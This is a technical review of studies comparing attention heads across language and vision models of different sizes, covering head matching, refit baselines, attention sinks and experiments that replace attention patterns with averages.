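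Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) show in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* how much averaging can hide in real models. They studied 67 open models with 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters. For each head and each token, they multiplied the average attention the token received by the length of the vector the head would write from it. Adding these products up over heads gives a profile of which tokens the model attends to, and adding them up over tokens gives a profile of how much each head contributes to the total.

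To compare token profiles across tokenisers, Maiorca and colleagues gave each character the value of its token and removed the general effect of position in the document. On average, a model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. The head profiles were much less alike. When heads were grouped into ten bands by relative depth, the correlation between models of different architectures was 0.37. Within one model, the correlation between profiles from two halves of the documents was 0.99.

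Two models can therefore direct attention to the same tokens while distributing that attention very differently across their layers. A weak and a strong model could have similar averaged patterns even if their individual heads differ a great deal. Token profiles do vary somewhat with the models' predictions, since among pairs of models that shared a tokeniser, those with more similar next-token predictions also had more similar token profiles.

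Another option is to compare heads only within each model, then compare the resulting numbers across models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) does this to study whether models use the same heads for grammar in different languages. It measures how similar the important heads are across two languages within each model, then compares that similarity between models.

### Matching heads by their patterns

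Matching compares individual heads, usually by cosine similarity, which treats each attention pattern as one long list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of their vector lengths. The score ranges from 0 for patterns with no overlap to 1 for identical patterns.

Here are invented patterns for two models, X and Y, with two heads each, on a text of three tokens:

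| Head | Token 1 attends to | Token 2 attends to | Token 3 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| X2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Y1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Y2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |

X1 and Y2 mostly look at the previous token. For this pair, the products add up to 1 + 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 2.33. The squares of X1's entries add up to 2.48 and those of Y2's to 2.22, so the similarity is 2.33 / √(2.48 × 2.22) = 0.99. The same calculation for every pair gives:

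| | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| X2 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

X1's best match is Y2, and X2's best match is Y1. The average similarity is 0.98 for these matches, compared with 0.82 for heads with the same number, so most of the apparent difference between the two models came from how their heads were numbered.

In this example each head gets a different partner, but the method doesn't guarantee this. If model Y had two previous-token heads and no head like X2, both of X's heads would have to match a previous-token head, possibly the same one. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) requires a one-to-one pairing and chooses the one with the best total score. It also compares the heads' outputs rather than their patterns, which takes account of what information the heads move as well as which tokens they attend to. Like the heads, the entries of an output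 vector have no fixed order, so the method first has to line up the entries for each pair of heads.

High cosine similarities tend to overstate how alike two heads are. In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so every pattern starts with the same row. X1 and Y1 score 0.85 overall but only 0.45 on the third token's row, where they differ most. Attention sinks also raise the similarity. Two heads that each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.2 on different tokens from each other have a similarity of 0.94 on that row. Taking the best match also favours layers with more heads, since there are more candidates.

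### How similar are the heads of retrained models?

Among the studies of retrained models covered here, the largest test of matching is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), by Bali, Stanley and colleagues. They trained each of 26 model configurations repeatedly on the same data from different random starts, then measured how well the heads matched across the resulting models. Twenty-four configurations were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, trained with either the Adam or AdamW algorithm. The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters, trained with each algorithm. They trained 50 models for each small configuration and 5 for each GPT-2 configuration, or 1,210 in total.

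For each head $h$ in one refit $m$, which serves as the anchor, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other refit and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\!\left(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of refits, $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $A_h^m(p)$ is the pattern of head $h$ in refit $m$ on prompt $p$. They call $S_h$ the stability of the head.

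In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing matches from any layer raised stability only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more scattered.

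The high figure for layer 1 may partly reflect similarity among its heads, so it doesn't show that each head has its own counterpart in every refit. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of a model, and found that those in early and late layers resembled one another more than those in the middle. If all the heads in a layer had the same pattern, each would have a perfect match in any other refit with that pattern. Some of the dip in the middle may therefore reflect greater variety among the heads there. Pairing heads one-to-one wouldn't remove this problem, but comparing each best match with the layer's typical similarity would help show how specific the match is.

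Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. The identical first row probably also explains part of the fall, because it is a fifth of the rows for a 5-token prompt but only a fiftieth for a 50-token one. Stability scores are therefore not comparable between sets of prompts of different lengths.

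The training algorithm also affected stability. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, separately from the update that reduces the loss. Stability was clearly higher with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward networks, but the shallower models with feed-forward networks gained little. Performance on held-out text hardly changed, so heads can become more reproducible without the model improving.

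Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in every configuration with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each figure came from only 4, 8 or 12 layers. Attention sinks may also explain the gain, because Gu and colleagues found more of them when they increased weight decay, and two heads that attend mostly to the first token will match well whatever else they do. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show whether AdamW's advantage remains.

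To see whether the unstable heads mattered, the researchers zero-ablated each head in the anchor model and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then correlated stability with importance within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative in deeper layers, so unstable heads mattered more there, relative to other heads in the same layer. But the researchers acknowledge that the correlations were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, correlations of around 0.4 in either direction would be common even if stability and importance were unrelated. The trend seems plausible, but it only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that the most critical heads may be the hardest to reproduce.

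Refits also agreed more closely in their residual streams than in their attention heads. This could explain how models with different heads produce similar answers, and it fits with proofs that equally good models can have different patterns. However, Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with a different measure that ignores rotations of the vectors, so the scores aren't on the same scale as those for the heads.

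### Previous-token heads appear on schedule but not in a fixed place

Trott compared training runs of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. He took nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured attention to the previous token at 16 checkpoints during training, using sentences from ten English stories. For each model he recorded the highest score of any head, so he did not need to match heads across models.

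In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. On average, the curves correlated at 0.99 between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth was not very consistent across sizes either. When Trott scored the heads in other ways, such as by the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the current one, the findings about timing held but those about location changed.

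With nine runs per size, Trott could also test whether size made a difference beyond the variation between runs. In larger models, previous-token attention developed slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The differences were statistically significant, but part of the higher peak could come from taking the highest score in each model, since larger models have more heads and therefore more chances of a high score. Trott also notes that he measured only which tokens the heads attend to, not what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

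The layer containing the previous-token heads varies between Pythia runs of the same size, so finding these heads in different layers in one small model and one large one would not be enough to conclude that size moved them. The difference in timing is better supported because it is consistent across nine runs.

### The refit baseline

The similarity between equally good refits is the baseline for comparing a weak model with a strong one. Suppose the heads in one layer of a strong model have an average similarity of 0.68 to those of a weak model. If equally good refits of the strong model have a similarity of only 0.70 to each other, nearly all of the difference between the weak and strong models would be there even without a gap in performance. If the refits have a similarity of 0.95, the weak model does seem to attend differently.

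The baseline has to use the same prompts, the same matching rule and, as far as possible, the same number of candidate heads as the main comparison. It should also reproduce whatever could vary by chance in that comparison. Models of different sizes start from different random weights, so their baseline should use models retrained from scratch with new random weights. A base model and its chat version share their starting weights, so it is better to repeat the post-training from the same base model with the examples in a different order. Retraining from scratch would overstate how much those two models could differ by chance.

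Gao and colleagues give a reference value for judging differences, which is unusual in comparisons of large models. Their reference is the difference between two versions of Vicuna 13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA. The two versions share their training data but differ slightly in formatting and in how the loss is calculated. The difference between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models exceeded this reference in all three model families they tested. The difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version exceeded it only for Vicuna 13B.

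Their reference is sensible for studying instruction tuning, because both versions of Vicuna start from the same LLaMA weights, but it is too lenient for comparing model sizes. LLaMA 7B and 13B were pretrained separately, so their attention would probably differ more than that of two Vicunas even if size had no effect. The researchers also used the 13B reference for the 7B models because it was lower and less variable than the 7B one. Using a lower reference makes differences more likely to count as large.

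Of the other comparisons, Trott's has a proper baseline for size, with nine runs at each size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for heads that help work out the meaning of ambiguous words. It mainly studies one 14-million-parameter and one 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but repeats its analysis on nine runs of the smaller one. For token profiles, Maiorca and colleagues show the agreement between ten runs of Pythia 410M beside their results. For head profiles, they compare against a random reordering of each model's heads, which shows the agreement expected by chance but not how much two refits would differ.

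For most large models, nobody outside the developer can calculate the baseline, because only one training run is public. Trott suggests using families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have released more of the training process. Bali and colleagues retrained models with at most 124 million parameters, and they refit the largest only five times for each training algorithm, so their stability figures may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

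## What do larger models attend to that smaller ones do not?

Larger language models seem to attend a little more to relevant words far back in the text, and much more to the first token, which carries little information. Larger vision models trained without labels attend less to the main object in a picture, at least in their last layer. In most of these comparisons the larger model also performs better, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in attention is related to size or performance. The comparisons of large models also lack a proper refit baseline, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

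### The name at the start of a biography

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B with 70B and Gemma 2 2B with 9B on short invented biographies. (This is a different team from the Gao and colleagues who compared versions of LLaMA.) Each biography gives a person's name, date of birth, city, university, subject and employer, in that order. One begins "Liam Thompson was born on January 5, 1990" and ends four sentences later with his job at the British Museum.

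The researchers fine-tuned each model on the biographies and asked it questions about the people. The models remembered the early facts much better than the late ones. Llama 3 8B got 82% of birth dates exactly right but only 9% of employers, while the 70B version got 98% and 66%. When the researchers changed the order of the facts, accuracy still fell with distance from the name, so the type of fact was not the main problem.

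They then looked at attention from the word just before the answer, such as "at" in "at the British Museum", where the model has to predict the employer. They ranked the tokens in 100 biographies by attention weight, averaged over all layers and heads. All the models attended most to nearby words such as "professional" and "role", and then to the other facts about the person. The name almost never reached the top ten, although only the name shows whose employer this is.

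When Gao, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the small model's attention weights from the large model's, tokens in the name often showed the biggest increase, but tokens in the date of birth also ranked high. They attribute this to the number of tokens, since a date has about seven in Llama 3 and a name only 3.56 on average. Position is another possible reason, because the name and the date are the two earliest items in the text. A larger model that attends further back would show the same pattern without singling out the name as relevant.

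Because of the averaging, the comparison also can't show whether a few heads turned strongly towards the name or thousands shifted slightly.

In both pairs of models, the larger one also performs better. But Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, and Gemma recalled 63% of employers while Llama recalled only 9%. Comparing attention to the name in these two models would better test whether that attention is associated with performance, although they also differ in their training and tokenisers.

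### Using the difference to train models

Gao, Zhang and colleagues used the attention difference to decide which words to delete from the training text. They ranked the tokens by how much more attention the large model gave them than the small one, and deleted the token at rank $r$ with probability

$$p(r) = \alpha(1 - e^{-\beta r})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum probability of deletion and $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability rises with rank. For Gemma 2 9B, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.03$, which gives deletion probabilities of about 2% for the top-ranked token, 16% for the tenth and 47% for the fiftieth. Each model trained on the original of every biography and ten copies with tokens deleted. If the name ranks high, it stays in most copies, while the distracting words appear in only some.

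The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. "Own attention" means the ranking used ordinary attention weights instead of the difference between two models.

| Model | Fact | No deletion | Random deletion | Own attention | Attention difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | University | 17 | 7 | 19 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Employer | 18 | 21 | 23 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | University | 61 | 52 | 49 | 84 |
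| Gemma 2 9B | Employer | 63 | 51 | 44 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B | University | 30 | 11 | 24 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Employer | 17 | 24 | 21 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | University | 42 | 71 | 51 | 90 |
| Llama 3 70B | Employer | 66 | 71 | 61 | 96 |

The gains are large for the bigger model in each pair, but Llama 3 8B didn't improve on universities. Some of the smaller gains may be noise, because the paper reports plain fine-tuning twice and the two results differ by as much as ten points (51% and 61% for Gemma 2 9B on universities). On questions about Wikipedia articles, the method beat plain fine-tuning by only 2.6 to 4.5 points.

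These results suggest that the tokens with the largest attention differences are worth keeping in the training text. They are weaker evidence that larger models remember more because they attend to those tokens, since the experiment changed the text, not any model's attention. If smaller models remembered less mainly because they paid too little attention to the name, one might expect the method to help them most, but the larger model gained more in both pairs. A useful control would be to protect the name, or just the earliest words, without consulting any model's attention. If that worked equally well, comparing large and small models would be unnecessary.

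### Attention sinks in larger Llama models

Barbero and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts. They measured the sink rate with a cutoff of 0.8 of a head's attention, much stricter than the usual 0.3. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above the cutoff | Number of heads below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
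| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

Most of the increase comes between 8B and 70B. Barbero and colleagues describe the smallest model as significantly more active than the others, which is true of the share of heads that attend elsewhere. But the largest model has about six times as many of those heads in absolute terms. (The 78.3% is a share of heads, not of attention. On its own it would allow the first token's share of all attention to be anywhere from 63% to 96%.)

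Barbero and colleagues argue that larger models need more sinks because attention mixes information between positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful, a problem they call over-mixing. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

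A path goes from $i$ to $j$ through intermediate positions $k_1, k_2$ and so on, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ sums the heads' attention weights for one step, with an extra term when the path stays at the same position. $C$ limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. More layers, more heads and longer texts can raise the limit.

Attention sinks lower the contribution of paths through other tokens. Suppose two layers have one head each, and each head gives half its attention to a particular earlier token. Ignoring the extra term, the path through those two weights contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each head instead gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and divides the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions as before, each weight falls to 0.1 and the path contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

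This explains how sinks could protect a deep model, but lowering an upper limit doesn't show that the actual effect falls. The derivation also ignores that changing a token can alter the attention weights. For more direct evidence, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they removed the start token, but removing the token may have damaged the model in other ways. In a small model they trained with the start token always first, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

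In their small models, sinks also became much more common without any improvement in performance. Two models of about 120 million parameters had sink rates of 28% and 91% at the usual cutoff, depending on how the training text used the start token, but both had a validation loss of 2.67. Sinks were also nearly absent after training on stretches of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones, again with similar losses. The rise in sinks across Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't explain why the larger models perform better. A very deep model might still do worse without sinks, but comparing three already trained models can't test that.

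A larger model can attend more to both the first token and a relevant name than a smaller one does, if it attends less to other words. For example, a small model might give 0.50 of its attention to the first token, 0.02 to the name and 0.48 to everything else, while a large one gives them 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26. Attention to the name doubles, even though the total for all words after the first token falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

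### Comparisons with human readers

In an earlier study of LLaMA, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models attend to text more as people do. They used eye-tracking data from 52 native and 56 non-native English speakers who had read five science articles one sentence at a time, and counted how often each reader's eyes moved back from one word to another. For each layer of a model, they found the weighted sum of the heads' attention patterns that best matched these movements. They then divided the best layer's score by the score obtained when the readers' group average is used to predict each individual.

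| Model | Loss on the articles | Resemblance to native readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.3264 | 35.0% |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.2408 | 53.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.2406 | 55.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.2372 | 63.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.2375 | 64.1% |

Gao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.875 between a model's loss and how closely its attention resembles that of native readers, across nine models, including four chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. They conclude that more human-like attention goes with better prediction. But the result depends heavily on GPT-2 Large, which is much smaller and weaker than the rest. Without it, their figures give a correlation of −0.58, which could plausibly be chance with only eight models. Resemblance tracks model size more closely than it tracks loss. It rose between 7B and 13B although the loss hardly changed, and again between 30B and 65B although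 the loss got very slightly worse.

Larger models also have more heads per layer, which gives the fitting procedure more patterns to combine and makes a good fit easier. This probably explains only a small part of the 11-point increase between 7B and 65B, because there are thousands of word pairs to fit.

The same study measured how well three fixed patterns could predict a model's attention: attention to the first word, to the previous word and to the current word. The 13B models followed these "trivial" patterns less than the 7B models did in their deeper layers, but slightly more in the second quarter of their layers. Non-native readers followed the patterns more than native readers did, and all the LLaMA-based models resembled non-native readers more than native ones.

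Larger models could rely less on trivial patterns and still have more sinks. Gao and colleagues dropped the start token, so their "first word" is the first real word of the sentence. Their result shows that larger models divide attention among the words differently, but it doesn't show whether the start token also takes a larger share.

### Local attention in vision transformers

Early studies of vision transformers examined whether heads attend to nearby patches or across the whole image. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, can only combine nearby areas in their early layers, whereas a transformer has to learn to do this.

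In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far each head attends from one image patch to others, averaged over 5,000 inputs. After training on about 300 million images, large models had both short-range and long-range heads in their lowest layers, and only long-range heads in their highest layers. Models of the same size trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and were much less accurate.

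Size can't explain this difference, because the architectures were the same. More data improved accuracy and produced local heads, but the comparison doesn't show that the local heads caused the improvement. The amount of data a model needs to learn local attention may depend on its size, since a smaller model learned some from ImageNet alone.

The training method can also produce local heads, without more data. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a vision transformer with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images. Some versions used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The most local head's average attention distance was at most 0.024 of the image grid's diagonal in every version with CutMix, and at least 0.210 in every version without it.

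The lowest average attention distance was 0.008. Neighbouring patches in the 8 × 8 grid are 0.101 apart, so a head with this average must keep at least 92% of its attention to patches on the patch it is attending from. It therefore moves very little information between patches. A short attention distance does not, on its own, show that a head collects useful detail from its surroundings.

The training objective also affects how far heads attend. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found only long-range heads in the last layers of models trained with labels, with captions or by contrasting images, but both long-range and short-range heads in those of models trained to reconstruct missing parts of an image.

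d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, give better evidence that local attention can improve performance, because they changed the attention itself. In the first ten of the model's twelve layers, each head blends a pattern based on image content with one based only on position:

$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\,A^{\text{content}}_{ij} + g\,A^{\text{position}}_{ij}$$

Training sets $g$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The position pattern starts out local, and training can then change it. The local start helped more when there was less training data. With a tenth of ImageNet, one version of the model reached 59.7% accuracy with the local start and 56.9% without it. With all of ImageNet, the figures were 82.2% and 81.4%.

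Size had a less obvious effect. The smallest ConViT used position up to layer 4 and the largest up to layer 6, which d'Ascoli and colleagues take as a sign that larger models benefit more from starting with local attention. But the accuracy gain over a standard transformer was 0.9 points for the smallest model, 1.5 for the middle one and 0.6 for the largest. In a second set of models the gain grew with size, though the largest standard model trained poorly and scored below a smaller one.

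Changes during training are easier to interpret because the model's size stays fixed. In a standard 22-million-parameter transformer, attention became more local in every layer during the first few passes through the data. It then stayed local in the lower layers but spread out again in the upper ones.

### Smaller vision models attend more to the object

In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) found a clear case of larger models attending less to the relevant part of the input. They studied self-supervised vision transformers, which learn from images without labels. These models have a class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. The researchers averaged the class token's last-layer attention over heads and measured how much of it fell inside a box that annotators had drawn around the main object.

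| Model family | Images | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Waterbirds | ViT-S: 68.9% | ViT-B: 64.9% |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | ViT-S: 74.5% | ViT-G: 67.6% |
| DINOv3 | Waterbirds | ViT-S: 76.7% | ViT-7B: 57.7% |
| MAE | Waterbirds | ViT-B: 47.4% | ViT-H: 37.7% |
| iBOT | Waterbirds | ViT-S: 69.6% | ViT-L: 55.7% |

The trend doesn't hold for all vision transformers. In OpenCLIP, a family trained to match images with captions, the smallest model was the worst at locating the object. Its strongest point of attention fell inside the box in only 17% of Waterbirds images, compared with 82% for a larger version. A model with the larger version's architecture and objective but different training data also scored 17%. Small size isn't sufficient either, since a small model trained with labels located objects poorly despite having the same architecture and training images as the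 small DINO model.

Larger models have more heads, so averaging across them could make the models' attention look more diffuse. When Rammohan and colleagues combined the heads in other ways, the attention became more concentrated, but often on something other than the main object.

The choice of layer matters more. In versions of DINOv2 with register tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image), the two smaller models attended most to the object in their last layer. ViT-L peaked at layer 21 of 24 and ViT-G at layer 32 of 40. The share of attention inside the box around the object then fell by 12 or 13 points on Waterbirds and by 4 to 6 points on ImageNet.

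Over the same layers on Waterbirds, the share of ViT-G's class-token attention going to register tokens rose from 41% at the peak to 55% at the end, while the share going to image patches fell from 57% to 40%. This looks similar to an attention sink, although register tokens may hold useful information about the image as a whole. Register tokens can't fully explain the trend, because Rammohan and colleagues also found it in DINOv2 models without them.

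The larger models still produce better features. On Waterbirds, a simple classifier scored 92.8% with ViT-G's features and 72.7% with ViT-S's, in each case on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. ViT-G did much better even though its last layer attended less to the bird. Its earlier layers may already have gathered the information needed to identify it.

In Rammohan and colleagues' method, the small model chooses where to crop and the large one processes the crops. When ViT-G processed the crops, those chosen by ViT-S gave 94.4% on the same measure, compared with 89.9% for those chosen by ViT-G's last layer and 47.4% for random crops. Looking at the right place clearly matters when the crop removes everything else, but these results are weaker evidence of how much ViT-G depends on its own last-layer attention when it sees the whole image. The small model also outperformed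 the largest model in its family less consistently at choosing crops when the larger one used its best layer, winning 16 of 25 comparisons.

Stronger models therefore attend more to relevant tokens in some settings and less in others. The results for biographies and images may conflict less than they seem to, because the biography results average over every layer, while the image results use only the last layer, and the largest vision models attend most to relevant tokens before that layer. Measuring both kinds of model layer by layer would help to settle this, as would more comparisons like that of Raghu and colleagues, in which the models differ in performance but not in size.

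## Do better models depend more on attention?

Better models may depend more on attention patterns that adapt to the text, but the evidence is inconclusive. In 2022, Hassid and colleagues replaced the attention patterns in six text-encoding models with fixed ones. The better models' performance fell further, but this may be partly because it started higher. Later experiments on models that generate text gave mixed results.

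A model can depend on attention in different ways. It may need patterns that adapt to each text, particular heads, or just some exchange of information between positions. For example, RoBERTa base scored 0.92 at finding names in text, 0.89 with fixed attention patterns, and only 0.57 with every head removed. The model therefore relied heavily on its attention layers for this task, even though their patterns hardly needed to adapt to the text.

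### Replacing each pattern with its average

For each head, Hassid and colleagues averaged the attention pattern over the training texts for a task, ignoring the labels:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A^h_i$$

$A^h_i$ is the pattern of head $h$ on text $i$, and $D$ is the set of texts. If the fifth token's weight on the fourth is 0.2 in one text and 0.6 in another, the average is 0.4. The head then uses the average pattern $C^h$ for every text. Its value vectors still come from the current text, so tokens still influence one another, but in proportions that depend only on their positions.

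The researchers did this to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 144 heads and a large version with 384. They froze the models and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from all the layers. They didn't fine-tune the models because that would have changed the weights, and they wanted to know how much the pretrained models used attention. Four of the six tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were finding names and labelling parts of speech.

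Replacing every attention pattern with an average lowered scores by 8% on average. Many heads already had fairly constant patterns. In about 90% of the averaged patterns for RoBERTa base, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of them put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. The choice of texts for the average made little difference, since using averages from the sentence-inference task changed RoBERTa base's scores on the other five tasks by at most 0.01.

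To find out which heads could most easily do without adaptive patterns, Hassid and colleagues blended the two kinds:

$$B^h_i = \lambda^h A^h_i + (1-\lambda^h)\,C^h$$

The weight $\lambda^h$ starts at 0.5 and trains along with the probe. Suppose a row of attention is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on the current text and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on average. With $\lambda^h = 0.5$, the head uses (0.25, 0.55, 0.20). If training lowers $\lambda^h$ to 0.1, it uses (0.37, 0.35, 0.28), which is close to the average. The researchers took a low $\lambda^h$ as a sign that the head depends less on adapting its attention to the text.

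They used these weights only to rank the heads. They then completely replaced the patterns of the lowest-ranked heads, left the other heads unchanged and trained a new probe. Replacing half the heads made little difference to the score in almost every case, and sometimes improved it. On sentence inference with RoBERTa base, replacing the lowest-ranked heads first worked better than replacing heads in random order or layer by layer from either end. Starting with the highest $\lambda^h$ worked worst.

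The ranking is useful, but $\lambda^h$ doesn't measure a head's overall importance. If a head has exactly the same pattern on every text, $A^h_i$ and $C^h$ are equal, so changing $\lambda^h$ has no effect and training leaves it at 0.5. Such a head could be essential even though replacing its pattern with $C^h$ wouldn't change the model's output. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that a better ranking might show even less dependence on adaptive patterns.

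### The shared-floor objection

Hassid and colleagues plotted each model's average score against its relative drop in score after they replaced all its attention patterns. They saw a clear trend of better models losing more, and suggested that making more use of attention might help explain why some models are better. But they tested only six models, two sizes from each of three families. The families differ in more than performance, and the two sizes within a family share much of their design.

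Their tables give the scores for both sizes of RoBERTa, so readers can check the trend task by task. The drops below are calculated from those rounded scores.

| Task | Base, before and after | Large, before and after | Base drop | Large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.34 | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.81 | 3.5% | 6.9% |
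| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 0.78 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.68 | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Names (NER) | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The large model lost more on all six tasks, although rounding could account for the difference on parts of speech. (Hassid and colleagues say that no drop exceeded 20%. For grammaticality, that is true only in percentage points, since the scores fell by 16 and 19 points, or more than a third.)

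The scores after the replacement suggest a less interesting explanation. The large model finished level with the base model or slightly behind it on five tasks, and was ahead only on grammaticality. Averaged over the six tasks, both finished at about 0.75. If $S$ is a model's original score and $F$ its score with fixed patterns, the relative drop is

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{F}{S}$$

When $F$ is the same for every model, the drop must rise with $S$. If $F$ is 0.75, the drop is 7% for an original score of 0.81 and 10% for one of 0.83. RoBERTa's average scores drop by almost exactly these amounts.

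Any damage that brings two models down to the same level will therefore seem to show that the better one depended more on whatever the researchers damaged. If they had disrupted the feed-forward networks instead and both models had again fallen to 0.75, the same reasoning would imply that better models depend more on feed-forward networks. Damaging another part of each model to a similar degree would help show whether the effect is specific to attention.

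Despite this objection, RoBERTa large does seem to need adaptive attention patterns to do better. It lost nearly all of its advantage when its patterns stopped adapting to the text. If the advantage had come mainly from what its feed-forward networks had learned about words, much of it could have survived. The large model might make more use of adaptive patterns, or fixed patterns might only disrupt it more. It has twice as many layers, so errors from the early layers can build up across more of them.

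How much further the models' scores could fall also varies by task. With every head removed, both versions scored 0.66 on sentence inference, only two or three points below their scores with fixed patterns. On names, both scored 0.57 without heads and 0.89 with fixed patterns, so their scores could have fallen much further. The objection is therefore most serious for tasks like sentence inference.

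Another test in the same study has a similar problem. Replacing the patterns hurt the base models more when they had to predict hidden words, the task used to pretrain BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Those three models' log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. The log perplexity of ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task, rose by only 0.44, but it started at 3.51. Hassid and colleagues think the first three suffered more because they were specialised for predicting hidden words. It's also possible that ELECTRA's score had less room to worsen because the model was already poor at the task.

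### Fixed patterns in models that generate text

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, similarly replaced attention with an average at different points in the training of Pythia models. Their average depends on which tokens are involved instead of where they are. If a head always attended from a closing bracket to an opening one, averaging by position would blur its pattern, because brackets can occur anywhere, but averaging by token would preserve most of it. Replacing a head's attention with the token-based average therefore removes mainly what is specific to the context.

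Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at least for frequent tokens. It started to raise the loss around the time the models began to use induction, and the increase then grew. This is better evidence than the comparison of six encoders, because the early and late checkpoints have the same architecture. The early results also show that the replacement isn't harmful in itself. But later layers may become more sensitive to unusual inputs as training goes on, so some of the growing effect could come from disrupting those layers rather than from greater dependence on attention.

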